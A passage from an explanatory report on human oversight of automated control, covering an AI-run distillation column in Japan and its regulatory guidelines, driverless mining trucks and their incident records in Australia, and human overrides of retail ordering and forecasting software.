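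Yokogawa built and maintained the AI, while JSR set the problem, connected the AI to the existing control system with Yokogawa's help, evaluated its safety and considered what protection a real plant would need. The company that would suffer from an accident therefore judged the AI's safety, although no announcement names the manager who approved direct control.

During the 35-day (840-hour) trial, the AI set valve positions directly instead of giving setpoints to a lower-level controller. ENEOS used rule-based limits to restrict what the AI could do, much as Google had accepted narrower limits when its cooling system began to act alone. The DCS alarms and interlocks stayed active, and the companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Operators never took over manually, and no product fell outside specification.

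Operators could also stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. For these two valves, that meant a person typing in positions every 15 minutes, because conventional controllers, which can run most of the plant's equipment, had never managed the job. The fallback therefore depends on operators keeping a skill they no longer practise. ENEOS Materials values the system partly because its experienced staff are retiring.

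### The year after the trial

The AI went back into operation in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. The companies reported stable operation over the following year, even though the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C and the feed composition changed daily. In March 2023 they announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system.

They also reported a 40 per cent cut in steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions. According to a footnote to the 2023 announcement, the cut is relative to the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that was half of the column's steam, for instance, the column's total would fall by 20 per cent. The AI was compared with manual control in an earlier period, not alternated with the operators day by day as in the Trane trials, so differences in weather and feed may account for some of the saving.

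The accounts differ on whether one model ran throughout. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an interview-based account of the project, describes a new and more stable version that began work in April 2022, after the shutdown. The 2023 announcement says that "the same AI control model" could remain in use after modifications during a routine shutdown, and presents this as evidence of robustness. Both could be true if the announcement refers to a later shutdown, or if Yokogawa regards the new version as the same model. The difference matters to an engineer deciding how much to trust the system, because a system that keeps working after a change to the plant provides evidence about its model only if the model stayed the same.

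By 2026 Sakura had reported more than four years of operation without model-related problems. The production team has been refining the controller. The version it described in the interview keeps the level within 5 per cent of the target, and the team wants to reduce that to about 2 per cent. If a new version performs poorly, the team plans to return to the current one. That precaution is useful, but it relies on someone noticing the poor performance before it causes an accident.

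### "Is it OK to stop the AI?"

When asked, the production team said they had "no worries at all" about letting AI control a real plant, because the plant had safety equipment and they could always switch the AI off. But one of them recalled several calls from operators during the 35 days asking whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that the operators had not thought of.

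Some of the unfamiliar moves were an advantage. One team member said that FKDPP can operate two valves at the same time, which a person cannot, and that the staff have since learned new techniques by watching it. But an operator on a night shift cannot easily tell a useful combination of unfamiliar moves from the start of a fault. Six months of advice had not fully prepared the operators for this, perhaps because they had been entering the settings themselves, at their own pace.

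The operators could have stopped the AI themselves, yet they called to ask first, perhaps because they were unsure the decision was theirs or were reluctant to end a trial meant to run without a break. It is unclear from the interview which reason applied, or what answer they got. Calling first delays any intervention. A short delay may do no harm on a column where people used to intervene every 15 minutes, but it could on faster equipment. The record of "no manual takeover" also partly reflects what the operators were told on the phone.

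Before such a trial, a company could give every operator written authority to stop the AI without asking, and agree not to count a stop as a failure by the operator. The team says operators are now comfortable letting FKDPP control the valves.

### What Japan's guidelines require

Before the trial began, Japan already had official advice on this kind of project in the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021). The industry ministry (METI), the labour ministry and the Fire and Disaster Management Agency issued the guidelines jointly. They are not binding, and the agency sent the revised edition to prefectures and fire services in a 2021 notice expressly as advice.

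Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the column trial for Yokogawa, and Masataka Masutani, who led production engineering on the JSR side, had worked together on the committee that wrote the guidelines. METI, which helped to issue the guidelines, also subsidised the trial. The companies therefore knew the guidelines well, but their project is not an independent test of them.

A company following the guidelines first defines what the whole system should achieve, then what the machine-learning part must do, and then how strictly to build and test that part. It sets separate requirements for performance and for avoiding risk. The required level for avoiding risk is 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1, with 1 the strictest. It depends on how much harm a wrong output could do and how much a person can intervene before the output affects the plant.

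| Worst plausible harm | AI acts directly | A person confirms the AI's decision | AI only informs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of ¥100 million or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Injury needing medical attention, or direct damage of ¥10 million or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or smaller direct damage | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
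| The same, but people could easily avoid it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Full assessment" means analysing the plant's whole set of safety systems under the international standards for functional safety, or redesigning the system until it has a lower requirement in the table. Those standards grade protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1, the least demanding, to 4. The ministries forbid companies to use machine learning for any function that needs SIL 2 or higher.

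The table shows how much the assessment requirements change when an agent moves from advice to direct control, even if its software stays the same. Where the worst plausible harm is a scratch, an advisory system needs level 0.1, while a system that acts directly needs the full assessment. The column project made this move. In the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), Yokogawa and JSR describe an AI trained on a simulator and tested on a year of data from the real column. It only presented settings to the operator, who decided what to do. Ten months after the ministries published that example, the AI was moving the valves, an arrangement the published assessment does not cover.

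In another project in the same collection, by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, the AI's output goes straight to the plant. Its designers required the AI to recognise when conditions were outside those it had trained on and to report "this is an unknown field". The Yokogawa and JSR example has no such requirement. The warning would help an operator on the loop know when to watch closely.

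A company can reduce the requirements on the AI by adding other protection, and the guidelines distinguish two types. An external safety mechanism checks the AI's output and corrects or blocks it, for example by rejecting any command to open a valve beyond 60 per cent. It can lower the required level by one step, but only if the company designs it to functional-safety standards and keeps it running at all times. An interlock responds only to the state of the plant, regardless of the AI's output. If independent interlocks already prevent the harm, the company can assess the AI as though the harm were less severe.

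The guidelines also cover reinforcement learning. The ministries require tests before such a system starts operating, although some developers put theirs into service and let it improve by experience. They advise companies to verify the simulator thoroughly, to update the model when equipment or procedures change, and to restrict the system's output if optimizing makes the process unstable. Each plant needs its own assessment, even when the software is the same.

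The guidelines do not cover faulty hardware, cyber security or the procedures of the staff responsible for safety. A company could therefore follow the guidelines in full and still leave its operators unsure whether they are allowed to stop the AI. The ministries intended to revisit the SIL limit as international discussion developed. ISO/IEC's later technical report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is part of that discussion.

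### What a clean record proves

In the interview, the production team said its current model was 100 per cent reliable. A record without failures can rule out high failure rates, but it cannot prove perfect reliability.

Suppose the AI fails at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour, and that one failure does not make another more likely. The probability of getting through n hours without any failure is then

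P(no failure in n hours) = e^(−λn)

Setting this probability to 5 per cent and solving for λ gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the 95 per cent upper bound. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Hours without a failure | Rate the record can rule out | That is, more than one failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 840 (the 35-day trial) | Above 1 in 280 hours | 12 days |
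| 35,000 (four years, at most) | Above 1 in 11,700 hours | 16 months |
| 300,000 (34 years) | Above 1 in 100,000 hours | 11 years |

The 35-day trial was an engineering achievement, but it is weak statistical evidence. A controller that failed on average once every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks, would have had a 43 per cent chance of passing it. Four years of operation provide much stronger evidence. The bound is the highest failure rate that the evidence doesn't exclude. It is not an estimate of the AI's true failure rate, which may be far lower.

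The last row is for comparison with IEC 61508, the main functional-safety standard. For a protective function that works continuously, the lowest level, SIL 1, requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or one in 100,000 hours. A company relying on its operating record alone would need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure to show that. It would still not meet the standard, which also sets requirements for how engineers develop safety software because software failure rates are so hard to establish.

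The four-year figure is also generous. It assumes that the AI ran continuously, although the plant had regular shutdowns. It treats all the versions as one controller, although strictly the count should restart with each new model. It assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones, but the 840 hours all fell in one winter. Above all, it depends on what counts as a failure. Off-specification product, a takeover by an operator and a dangerous rise in the level are different events, and it is unclear from "no model-related problems" which of them the company counted. The record might look clean even if an interlock or an operator had quietly corrected a bad decision.

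Running the same controller on ten columns would collect operating hours ten times as fast, but only if the columns were alike. The Japanese ministries insist on a separate assessment for each plant, which is a reason not to assume that they are.

A simple calculation shows why ENEOS does not use the AI as a safety system. Suppose the AI lets the level rise dangerously once in 11,700 hours, the worst rate compatible with four clean years. Suppose also that a separate interlock fails one time in ten when needed, which is the weak end of SIL 1 for equipment that acts only occasionally. Both would then fail together about once in 117,000 hours, a rate that would take decades of clean operation to demonstrate for the AI alone. If the 35-day trial were the only evidence, the same interlock would reduce the rate only to one in 2,800 hours, so the plant would need a much better one.

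This multiplication is valid only if the interlock and the AI fail for different reasons. If both read the level from the same sensor and it sticks, the AI may overfill the column without tripping the interlock. Engineers can check for a shared sensor on a wiring diagram, without waiting for years of data.

### Several agents at Fadhili

Yokogawa has since applied FKDPP on a larger scale. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. Natural gas can contain carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous. The plant washes the gas with a solution of amines, which absorb both, then uses steam to drive the absorbed gases out so it can reuse the solution. Too little amine or steam leaves the gas impure, and too much wastes energy.

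The method resembled the one at Yokkaichi. Yokogawa built a simulator, trained the agents on it, evaluated their reliability and connected them to the plant's control system so that the existing safety functions still applied. It introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until they controlled the core process. Widening authority by area limits the damage from an early mistake and gives operators time to learn how one section behaves under the agents before they take over the next. The announcement does not give the length of each phase or the test for starting the next, or mention a period when operators entered the AI's advice by hand.

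In initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent, electricity use fell by about 5 per cent, and the process was steadier and needed far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa's chief executive said the results had already exceeded expectations, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement gives no baseline period or number of operating hours, so a calculation like the one for Yokkaichi is impossible. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) repeats the companies' figures without adding measurements.

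The evidence from Yokkaichi has the same weakness. The companies themselves reported the 840 hours, the 40 per cent steam saving and the four years without model-related problems, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage of Sakura's talk. The figures may well be right, since a company would have little reason to keep the system for four years if it lost money. But outsiders cannot check how often operators intervened or how close the column came to its limits.

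Supervision is also harder with several agents. If one changes the flow of amine and another the steam that regenerates it, each agent's action is a disturbance for the other. Two agents that work well separately could still push the process back and forth. An operator who distrusts one agent has to know whether the others can safely continue without it or whether to stop them all. Yokogawa says the agents are coordinated but does not explain how, or what happens when one stops. The Japanese guidelines, which do not apply in Saudi Arabia, would not settle this either, because under them companies assess each machine-learning component separately.

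## Driverless haul trucks in open-pit mines

At Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in Western Australia, each controller oversees about 25 driverless trucks from Perth, roughly 1,500 kilometres away. The controllers are on the loop, like the operators at Yokkaichi, but they watch many machines instead of one column, and the machines share the site with people in ordinary vehicles.

The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes a visit to Greater Nammuldi, a group of three mines with more than 50 driverless trucks, each able to haul 300 tonnes. Rio Tinto then had over 360 across its mines in the region, about 84 per cent of its haul trucks there. Its neighbour Fortescue has 190, according to AusIMM's *IMARC 2025 productivity and innovation spotlight on automation*.

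Komatsu (2026), which brought out the first commercial driverless haul truck system in 2008, has now commissioned its 1,000th very large driverless truck. Most of the recent growth has been in China, which had 562 autonomous trucks in 2024 and 2,090 a year later, according to figures from the research company GlobalData reported by Mining Technology. By July 2026, GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 3,843 in China and 5,684 worldwide. The 2026 count includes trucks that are equipped to drive themselves but do not yet do so.

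### Roads, permissions and sensors

A haul truck carries rock from an excavator to a crusher or a dump. A driverless one has little freedom in how it gets there. Mine staff lay out the roads, intersections and turning loops in the control system and release them for use. The controller directs the truck along these routes, and the truck drives itself.

The system keeps trucks away from other vehicles partly by tracking every vehicle's position. Before the BBC's reporter could enter the gated autonomous zone, the driver of the company car logged on to the system, and a controller confirmed by radio that the car was visible in it. The system then used high-accuracy GPS to place a virtual bubble around the car, and the trucks slowed or stopped to stay clear of it. A screen in the car showed nearby vehicles and "permission lines", the stretches of road each truck was about to take.

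The trucks also have lasers and radars at the front and rear. If a rock falls off one truck, the next should detect it and stop. Some stop too readily, and the reporter saw a couple stop just because the road was rough. Every vehicle has a red emergency button that can stop the system.

The bubble covers only vehicles that carry the right equipment and have logged on. The truck's own sensors can detect other obstacles, but by the time these are within range, a heavy truck may not have room to stop.

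### Who holds which decision right

The main official guidance is *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice that the state regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, wrote with mine operators and equipment makers. The code divides responsibility between "system builders", who design and supply the technology, and "system operators", who use it. The table combines the code's recommendations with what the BBC saw at Rio Tinto.

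| Who | What they decide |
|---|---|
| Truck | How to follow its route, and when to slow or stop for an obstacle or a lost signal |
| Controller | Where each truck goes and which released route it takes |
| Field staff | Whether to press the emergency button, and how to recover a stopped truck within site rules |
| Mine management | Which procedures apply, who may enter the autonomous area, and whether to approve changes to roads or settings |
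| Equipment maker | What the system can safely do, and what conditions and maintenance it needs |
| Regulator | Whether the mine's plan is acceptable, and whether to order improvements or prohibit work |

The truck will stop for an obstacle even if the controller has sent it that way, and a field worker with an emergency button can override both. But neither the truck nor the field worker can approve a new road. Supervisors should refer any situation that the site rules do not cover to management, which is also responsible for making the formal appointments that mining law requires.

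A company opening an autonomous mine must submit a project management plan to the regulator. Introducing driverless trucks at an existing mine counts as a substantial change, so the company should submit an addendum. The plan covers the system's limits, its layers of protection, staff training and how the system fails to a safe state. The regulator expects an autonomous mine to be at least as safe as a conventional one, even when communications fail.

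Much of the code is advice. It uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for recommendations. A company can comply with the law by another method if it is at least as safe, but a court may still use the code as evidence of what the company ought to have known, and an inspector may cite it in an order.

The code is the most detailed guidance, but it does not apply to remote operations centres, such as the room in Perth from which Rio Tinto's controllers direct and supervise the trucks. Its provisions on competent controllers and clear roles cover only the mine. Mining companies and their controllers still have general safety duties.

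The code is also ageing. The current regulator, WorkSafe WA, has a page for it, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, that still refers to mining safety law from 1994 and 1995. The state has since adopted new regulations, and WorkSafe WA's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* presents a newer code on haul-road design, road maintenance and traffic plans. That code covers powered mobile equipment in general, so operators of mines with driverless trucks have to read both codes together.

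In practice, the roles of builder and operator can overlap. Caterpillar renewed an agreement for the "supply and operation" of its haulage system at three Fortescue mines (Caterpillar, 2026). The announcement does not state which daily decisions belong to Caterpillar's staff and which to Fortescue's, information that investigators would need after an accident.

### How many trucks one person can supervise

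A formula from robotics gives a first estimate. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out, N:

N = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. If each truck runs alone for 58 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of a controller's time, one controller could handle N = 1 + 58 ÷ 2 = 30 trucks.

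That result leaves the controller no spare time, since thirty trucks needing 2 minutes each fill the whole hour. It holds only if the trucks call one after another, with no gaps or overlaps. If 25 such trucks call at random, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one other will call while the controller is dealing with the first.

A single cause, such as rain or a failed radio mast, can stop many trucks at once, so calls to the controller do not arrive at random. If a mast failure halts ten trucks and the controller spends 2 minutes on each, the last truck waits 18 minutes for attention.

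Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to the formula:

N = 1 + neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time)

A vehicle that needs help waits if the operator is helping another or has not noticed the problem. If these two delays together average 2 minutes, the limit for the trucks described above falls from 30 to 15.

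Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulation with 12 people, mostly reserve or active-duty military personnel, who each supervised four drones on a bombing mission. Solving a problem took 81.5 seconds on average, and waiting in a queue took 35 seconds. When operators failed to notice a problem, the delay averaged 264 seconds. Lost awareness accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones.

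Including the delays cut the predicted number of drones per person by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the operators' software. The cut was smallest with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The operators who did worst had software that warned them of busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. They became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. An optimisation tool could distract a mine's controllers in the same way.

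Those cuts would reduce a theoretical limit of 30 trucks to between 10 and 19. This is only an illustration, because haul trucks differ from drones and only three people tested each version of the software. The study is better evidence that unnoticed problems matter than of how much they matter in a mine.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, by contrast, found in simulations that the largest workable team was always at least as big as the basic fan-out estimate, and that the order in which the person helped the robots also made a difference. A mine might reasonably let some trucks wait for help, since a parked truck reduces production but usually endangers nobody.

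Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. To stay below that level, a controller with 25 trucks could give each one no more than about 100 seconds an hour. It is unclear whether Rio Tinto's controllers stay below it, because the company has not published their interaction times and the BBC's ratio does not show how many trucks each person has on a given shift.

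The formula also doesn't measure quality. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot's neglect time increases if it moves more slowly, so a mine could raise N without moving any more ore. More seriously, a truck following a bad instruction may not call for help, and it then counts as running well under the formula.

### The water-cart collision

A driverless haul truck was carrying waste rock on a night shift when it hit a water cart, which sprays roads to keep down dust. WorkSafe WA, the regulator, published its findings in *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. Canadian Mining Journal's news item *SAFETY* places the collision at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in 2014.

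The controller directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to bring it under the excavator's bucket. The intersection and loop existed in the control system, but there was no sign or marking on the ground to warn drivers of them. The water cart was coming the other way, and its driver had no reason to expect a truck to turn across the road there.

The cart had a screen that could show the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. On realising where it was going, the driver tried to swerve. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and detected the cart too late to stop. The collision badly damaged the truck and left the driver with minor injuries.

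A controller watching the truck more closely would have seen it following its instructions. The regulator traced the problem to an earlier decision to release the loop in the control system without marking the intersection or telling people about it. The regulator also judged the mine's process for planning and assigning roads inadequate. The screen in the cart was meant to help in this situation, but it worked only if the driver looked at it and understood it while driving at night.

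The code of practice, published the following year, warns mines about "failure to convert virtual intersection to actual on the ground" and advises them to record changes to a work area before switching it between manual and autonomous driving. This implies that nobody should have the authority to release a road on screen until someone has checked the actual road.

### Trucks that moved during a recovery

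In a later near miss, a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks lost communications and stopped, as designed. The mine sent two operators to board the trucks and drive them away. Both trucks drove forward as the operators were trying to climb on, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*.

Someone standing beside a stopped truck cannot easily tell whether it has shut down or is waiting for permission to continue. The controller may not know either, because a communications failure that affects the truck can also remove crewed vehicles from the system. In this case, the regulator believed that both crewed and driverless vehicles had lost communications.

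WorkSafe WA (2021) required mines to define the safe states in which people may approach a truck, make those states recognisable in the field, and keep people away unless adequate controls are in place. Mines must also have robust networks and assess the risk of letting staff manually override safety controls. The regulator asked them to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control or having them follow another vehicle, so that nobody has to climb aboard.

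Restarting after a communications failure was also a concern in Queensland, where a driverless truck hit an excavator at the Goonyella coal mine. The chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects. The inspectorate advised the senior executives in charge of mine sites to review how their sites restart after an outage.

### Rain

On the night of 16 March 2019, with nobody nearby, two driverless trucks lost their grip on a wet road at Jimblebar and collided. *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* reports that one was empty and moving at 14 km/h, and the other was loaded and moving at 27 km/h.

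Once a truck is sliding, even good obstacle detection is little use, and an emergency stop may not help. Somebody has to judge earlier that the road has become too slippery, then slow the trucks or park them. A driver can feel a truck begin to slide, but a controller in a distant office has to learn of it from a sensor or a colleague at the mine.

The code of practice left this decision almost entirely to the mines. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* noted that the code contained nothing specific on heavy rain beyond a suggestion that operations stop "during adverse weather". The regulator issued an improvement notice that required adequate controls until its investigation ended. It stressed, in a statement quoted by the trade publication Fully Loaded, that controllers must be competent and that somebody must verify local conditions.

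### What the incident records can show

Robin Burgess-Limerick, who studies human factors in mining at the University of Queensland, has analysed mines' reports to regulators about incidents involving autonomous equipment. He told the BBC that automation is bringing a "step change" in safety, but that designers should pay more attention to the people who use it. In some incidents field staff lost track of what was happening, which better screens might have prevented. He also warned that controllers can have too much work, and that field staff can become so sure a truck will stop that they put themselves at risk.

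That last problem is a form of overtrust, and it affects people who don't supervise the trucks, so training only the controllers would not prevent it. For example, the driver of another vehicle who has seen the trucks stop a hundred times may pull out in front of one.

*An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (Pascoe, 2020) compares the causes of recorded incidents with the experiences of people who worked around the trucks. Using both is sensible because an incident report may record that a driver entered a truck's path without explaining why that seemed safe at the time. The study covers only one mine, and practices elsewhere may differ.

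The New South Wales Resources Regulator's investigation, *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator*, found a similar mixture of causes. A bank of excavated material blocked the excavator operator's view of the dozers. The excavator operator and the person running the dozers talked to each other but did not establish where all the machines were. Staff had also received inconsistent training in the latest procedures.

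Official records are biased by reporting rules. Under the Western Australian code, a mine should report a truck that fails to stop on command but not one that fails to start. This makes sense for safety, but it leaves little in the records about the routine stoppages that take up a controller's day. The records are also unlikely to include occasions when a controller spotted a problem early and nothing happened.

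A count of incidents alone cannot show whether driverless trucks are safer than conventional ones. That requires comparing rates, such as collisions per million hours, for both kinds of truck doing similar work. Rio Tinto's head of Pilbara mines told the BBC that the company's data "clearly shows" a safer business, but the article does not include the data. Komatsu reports that its trucks have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes but does not give the number of collisions. The claim that driverless trucks are safer is plausible, since they have nobody in the cab to injure, but outsiders cannot measure the improvement from these figures.

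### Widening authority and taking it back

The code advises mines to "start simple and small" and build up capacity gradually. It recommends commissioning trucks in a segregated area, with documented tests and formal approval from the builder, the operator and the regulator.

The Roy Hill iron ore mine in Western Australia widened its trucks' authority by expanding the area where they could drive themselves. Epiroc, the Swedish company that supplied the system, signed the agreement between 2020 and 2022. It first ran a few converted trucks in controlled production zones to check the safety systems and round-the-clock operation before full deployment began in 2023. According to Canadian Mining Journal's *World's largest mixed-fleet autonomous mining operation goes live at Roy Hill*, Epiroc eventually converted all 78 trucks but at first assigned only 60 to autonomous duty. The Construction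 Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that the fleet had moved more than 500 million tonnes by November 2026. Epiroc's account does not include the test results that justified expanding beyond the first zones.

Within an approved area, the trucks' authority widens each time staff release a new road. Road releases can be far more frequent than software changes, and the water-cart collision shows that they need just as much care.

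The simplest arrangement keeps people out of the driverless trucks' area. A further step is mixed traffic, which starts with admitting crewed vehicles that the system can track. Greater Nammuldi does this, though its few remaining manual haul trucks still work in a separate part of the mine. Roy Hill was still connecting its support vehicles to the system when the last trucks were waiting to start. A manager told Mining Technology that road repairs can go on alongside driverless traffic at the Yimin coal mine in China. The trucks there have no cabs, so a recovery crew could not climb in and drive one away.

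Authority can also be withdrawn in stages. A truck can stop itself, or field staff can stop the system. The code calls for emergency procedures that isolate all or part of the autonomous area, and it suggests restricted modes of operation after less serious events. An inspector can go further and prohibit the work.

Restoring a truck's authority requires more care than withdrawing it. The code recommends testing a truck after repairs, a system change or a return to autonomous service. It also lists as a hazard the remote restart of a truck by someone who cannot properly see its surroundings. Anyone at the mine may need to stop a truck quickly, but the person who restarts it should first have confirmation from someone on the ground that nobody is standing beside it.

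## Automated ordering and forecasting in supply chains

A large retailer's ordering software makes far more decisions than a fleet of haul trucks, but a bad decision usually costs money instead of injuring anyone, and the buyer can often cancel an order before the goods leave the supplier. Companies can therefore test the value of human supervision by ignoring it in some cases, which a mine could not do with its emergency buttons. One retailer ignored its buyers' overrides in randomly chosen stores and measured the difference in profit.

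### Planning by exception

Ordering software forecasts demand for each product, then orders enough to bring stock up to a target based on the forecast. In the simplest version:

order = target − (stock on hand + stock already on its way), or nothing if the result is negative

If the stock target based on forecast demand is 500 units, and 320 are in the warehouse and 100 are on a ship, the software orders 80. A manufacturer can use the same kind of forecast to schedule production. In both cases, an error in the forecast affects what the company buys or makes.

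Alibaba owns the stock of more than 100,000 products on Tmall, its online shopping platform, and manages each one separately at about 20 main warehouses (Xie, Hao and colleagues, *DeepStock*, 2026). Nobody could check every order at that scale. The usual solution is planning by exception, in which software carries out decisions that fall within set limits and sends the others to a planner. An exception might be an unusually large order, a forecast that has jumped by half in a week, or a late delivery.

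The limits can depend on several things at once. An invented retailer might divide decision rights like this:

| | The software orders alone | A planner approves first |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Up to €10,000 | Above €10,000 |
| Product | Established, with years of sales records | Newly launched |
| Supplier | Regular supplier on an agreed contract | New supplier, or one with recent delivery problems |
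| Reversibility | The retailer can cancel or return the goods | The goods are made to order or will soon expire |

An order that met any condition in the last column would need the planner's approval, so the planner is in the loop for those orders. For the rest, the planner is on the loop only if there is time to review the orders and cancel bad ones. Otherwise, the planner is out of the loop.

The €10,000 limit would not stop the software from placing three orders of €9,000 with one supplier in a day, so the retailer should also cap the total. Orders that the software fails to place are harder to catch. If the stock record shows 40 units but the shelf is empty, the software orders nothing, and a rule based only on orders will never alert the planner.

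### When overrides helped and when they hurt

Planners can also change forecasts that nobody has flagged, and many do. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual demand. On average, planners' adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

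An earlier working paper from the same project, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), describes three manufacturers (of drugs, food and household products) and a retailer. At each company, staff from departments such as marketing, sales and production met to review the software's forecasts for key products. The manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 per cent of the forecasts in the study, while the retailer changed 8 per cent in one product group and 14 per cent in another.

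| | Average error before the change | Average error after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 51% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 21% |

The errors are percentages of actual demand, excluding the most extreme values. When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, they doubled its average error, and the direction of the change was right about as often as chance. The manufacturers' median error fell slightly after upward changes, from 20.2 to 17.6 per cent, so a minority of very poor changes pulled their average up.

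Fildes and colleagues attribute much of this to optimism. A planner who expects a promotion to succeed raises the forecast too far, or raises it when demand is about to fall. At the manufacturers, 43 per cent of the upward changes that followed a change in the wrong direction were also wrong, so the planners were not simply a month early. A company could respond by blocking small changes and asking for a written reason for large increases.

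Forecast accuracy is only a proxy for profit, but an experiment at a car parts retailer measured profit directly. The retailer's software flagged poorly selling products so that stores could stop stocking them, but its buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested whether the buyers were right by having some stores follow their overrides and others, chosen at random, follow the software. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

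The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall but raised it by more than 23 per cent for products new to the market. The software had little sales history for new parts, whereas the buyers heard in conversation with car manufacturers which parts were failing. Manufacturers know this early because dealers buy replacement parts from them while cars are under warranty. Most of the products were older, and the software already had enough sales history for those, so the buyers lost more on them than they gained on the new ones.

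Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a count of overrides. The result suggests giving buyers authority over new products and the software authority over old ones. It may not carry over to other kinds of shop, because car parts sell slowly, with stock turning over about once a year, and customers who can't get a part at once go elsewhere.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele let merchants change the demand forecast before the ordering software used it, instead of overturning the software's decision afterwards. Profit was 4.92 per cent higher on average than with full automation. People may do better when they supply missing information and leave the calculation to the software, but the two trials do not prove this because they also involved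 different tasks.

Kesavan and colleagues explain in their appendix why even a well-informed change can make a forecast worse. If ε is the software's error and η is the merchant's change, the spread of errors after the change is

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η)

Merchants' changes to the software's forecasts, η, add variance, Var(η). They reduce the total variance of the forecast error only if they offset the software's error, ε, enough that Cov(ε, η) is below −½ Var(η). In the experiment, the changes added 2,361 units of variance and removed 4,130, so they improved the forecasts overall. Merchants who knew half as much could have made the forecasts worse even while being right more often than not.

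About 97 per cent of the net gain from the merchants' changes to forecasts came from the fifth of products with the highest gross margins. In three of the lower-margin tenths, the changes reduced profit. Yet the merchants changed the forecasts for about four in five established products, whether the margin was high or low. Limits based on margin could direct their changes to the products where their judgement is worth most, and would also save them time.

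In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm assigned items to boxes, and the workers packing them departed from its instructions on 5.8 per cent of packages. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found two reasons. Some workers had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. Others found the prescribed arrangement too complicated or did not want to follow it. Overall, the departures made packing slower.

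Sun and colleagues used a record of overrides to improve Alibaba's software instead of having the company order workers to comply. Their algorithm predicts when a worker is likely to switch to a larger box and recommends one in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or new version in a two-week trial in 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to a summary from Northwestern's Kellogg School. Among packages where the algorithm expected a switch, the rate of switching fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

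Store managers may also have different aims from the software. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examined 19,417 combinations of product and store in five supermarkets and found that managers consistently changed the software's recommended orders. One explanation is that the software minimises only the costs it has been given, while a manager may answer for other things, such as having enough staff to unpack a delivery. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, found that managers constantly postponed orders the software recommended and rushed to place orders it did not. A company cannot tell from the number of overrides alone whether its managers are correcting the software's mistakes or pursuing other aims.

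### When a review is worth its cost

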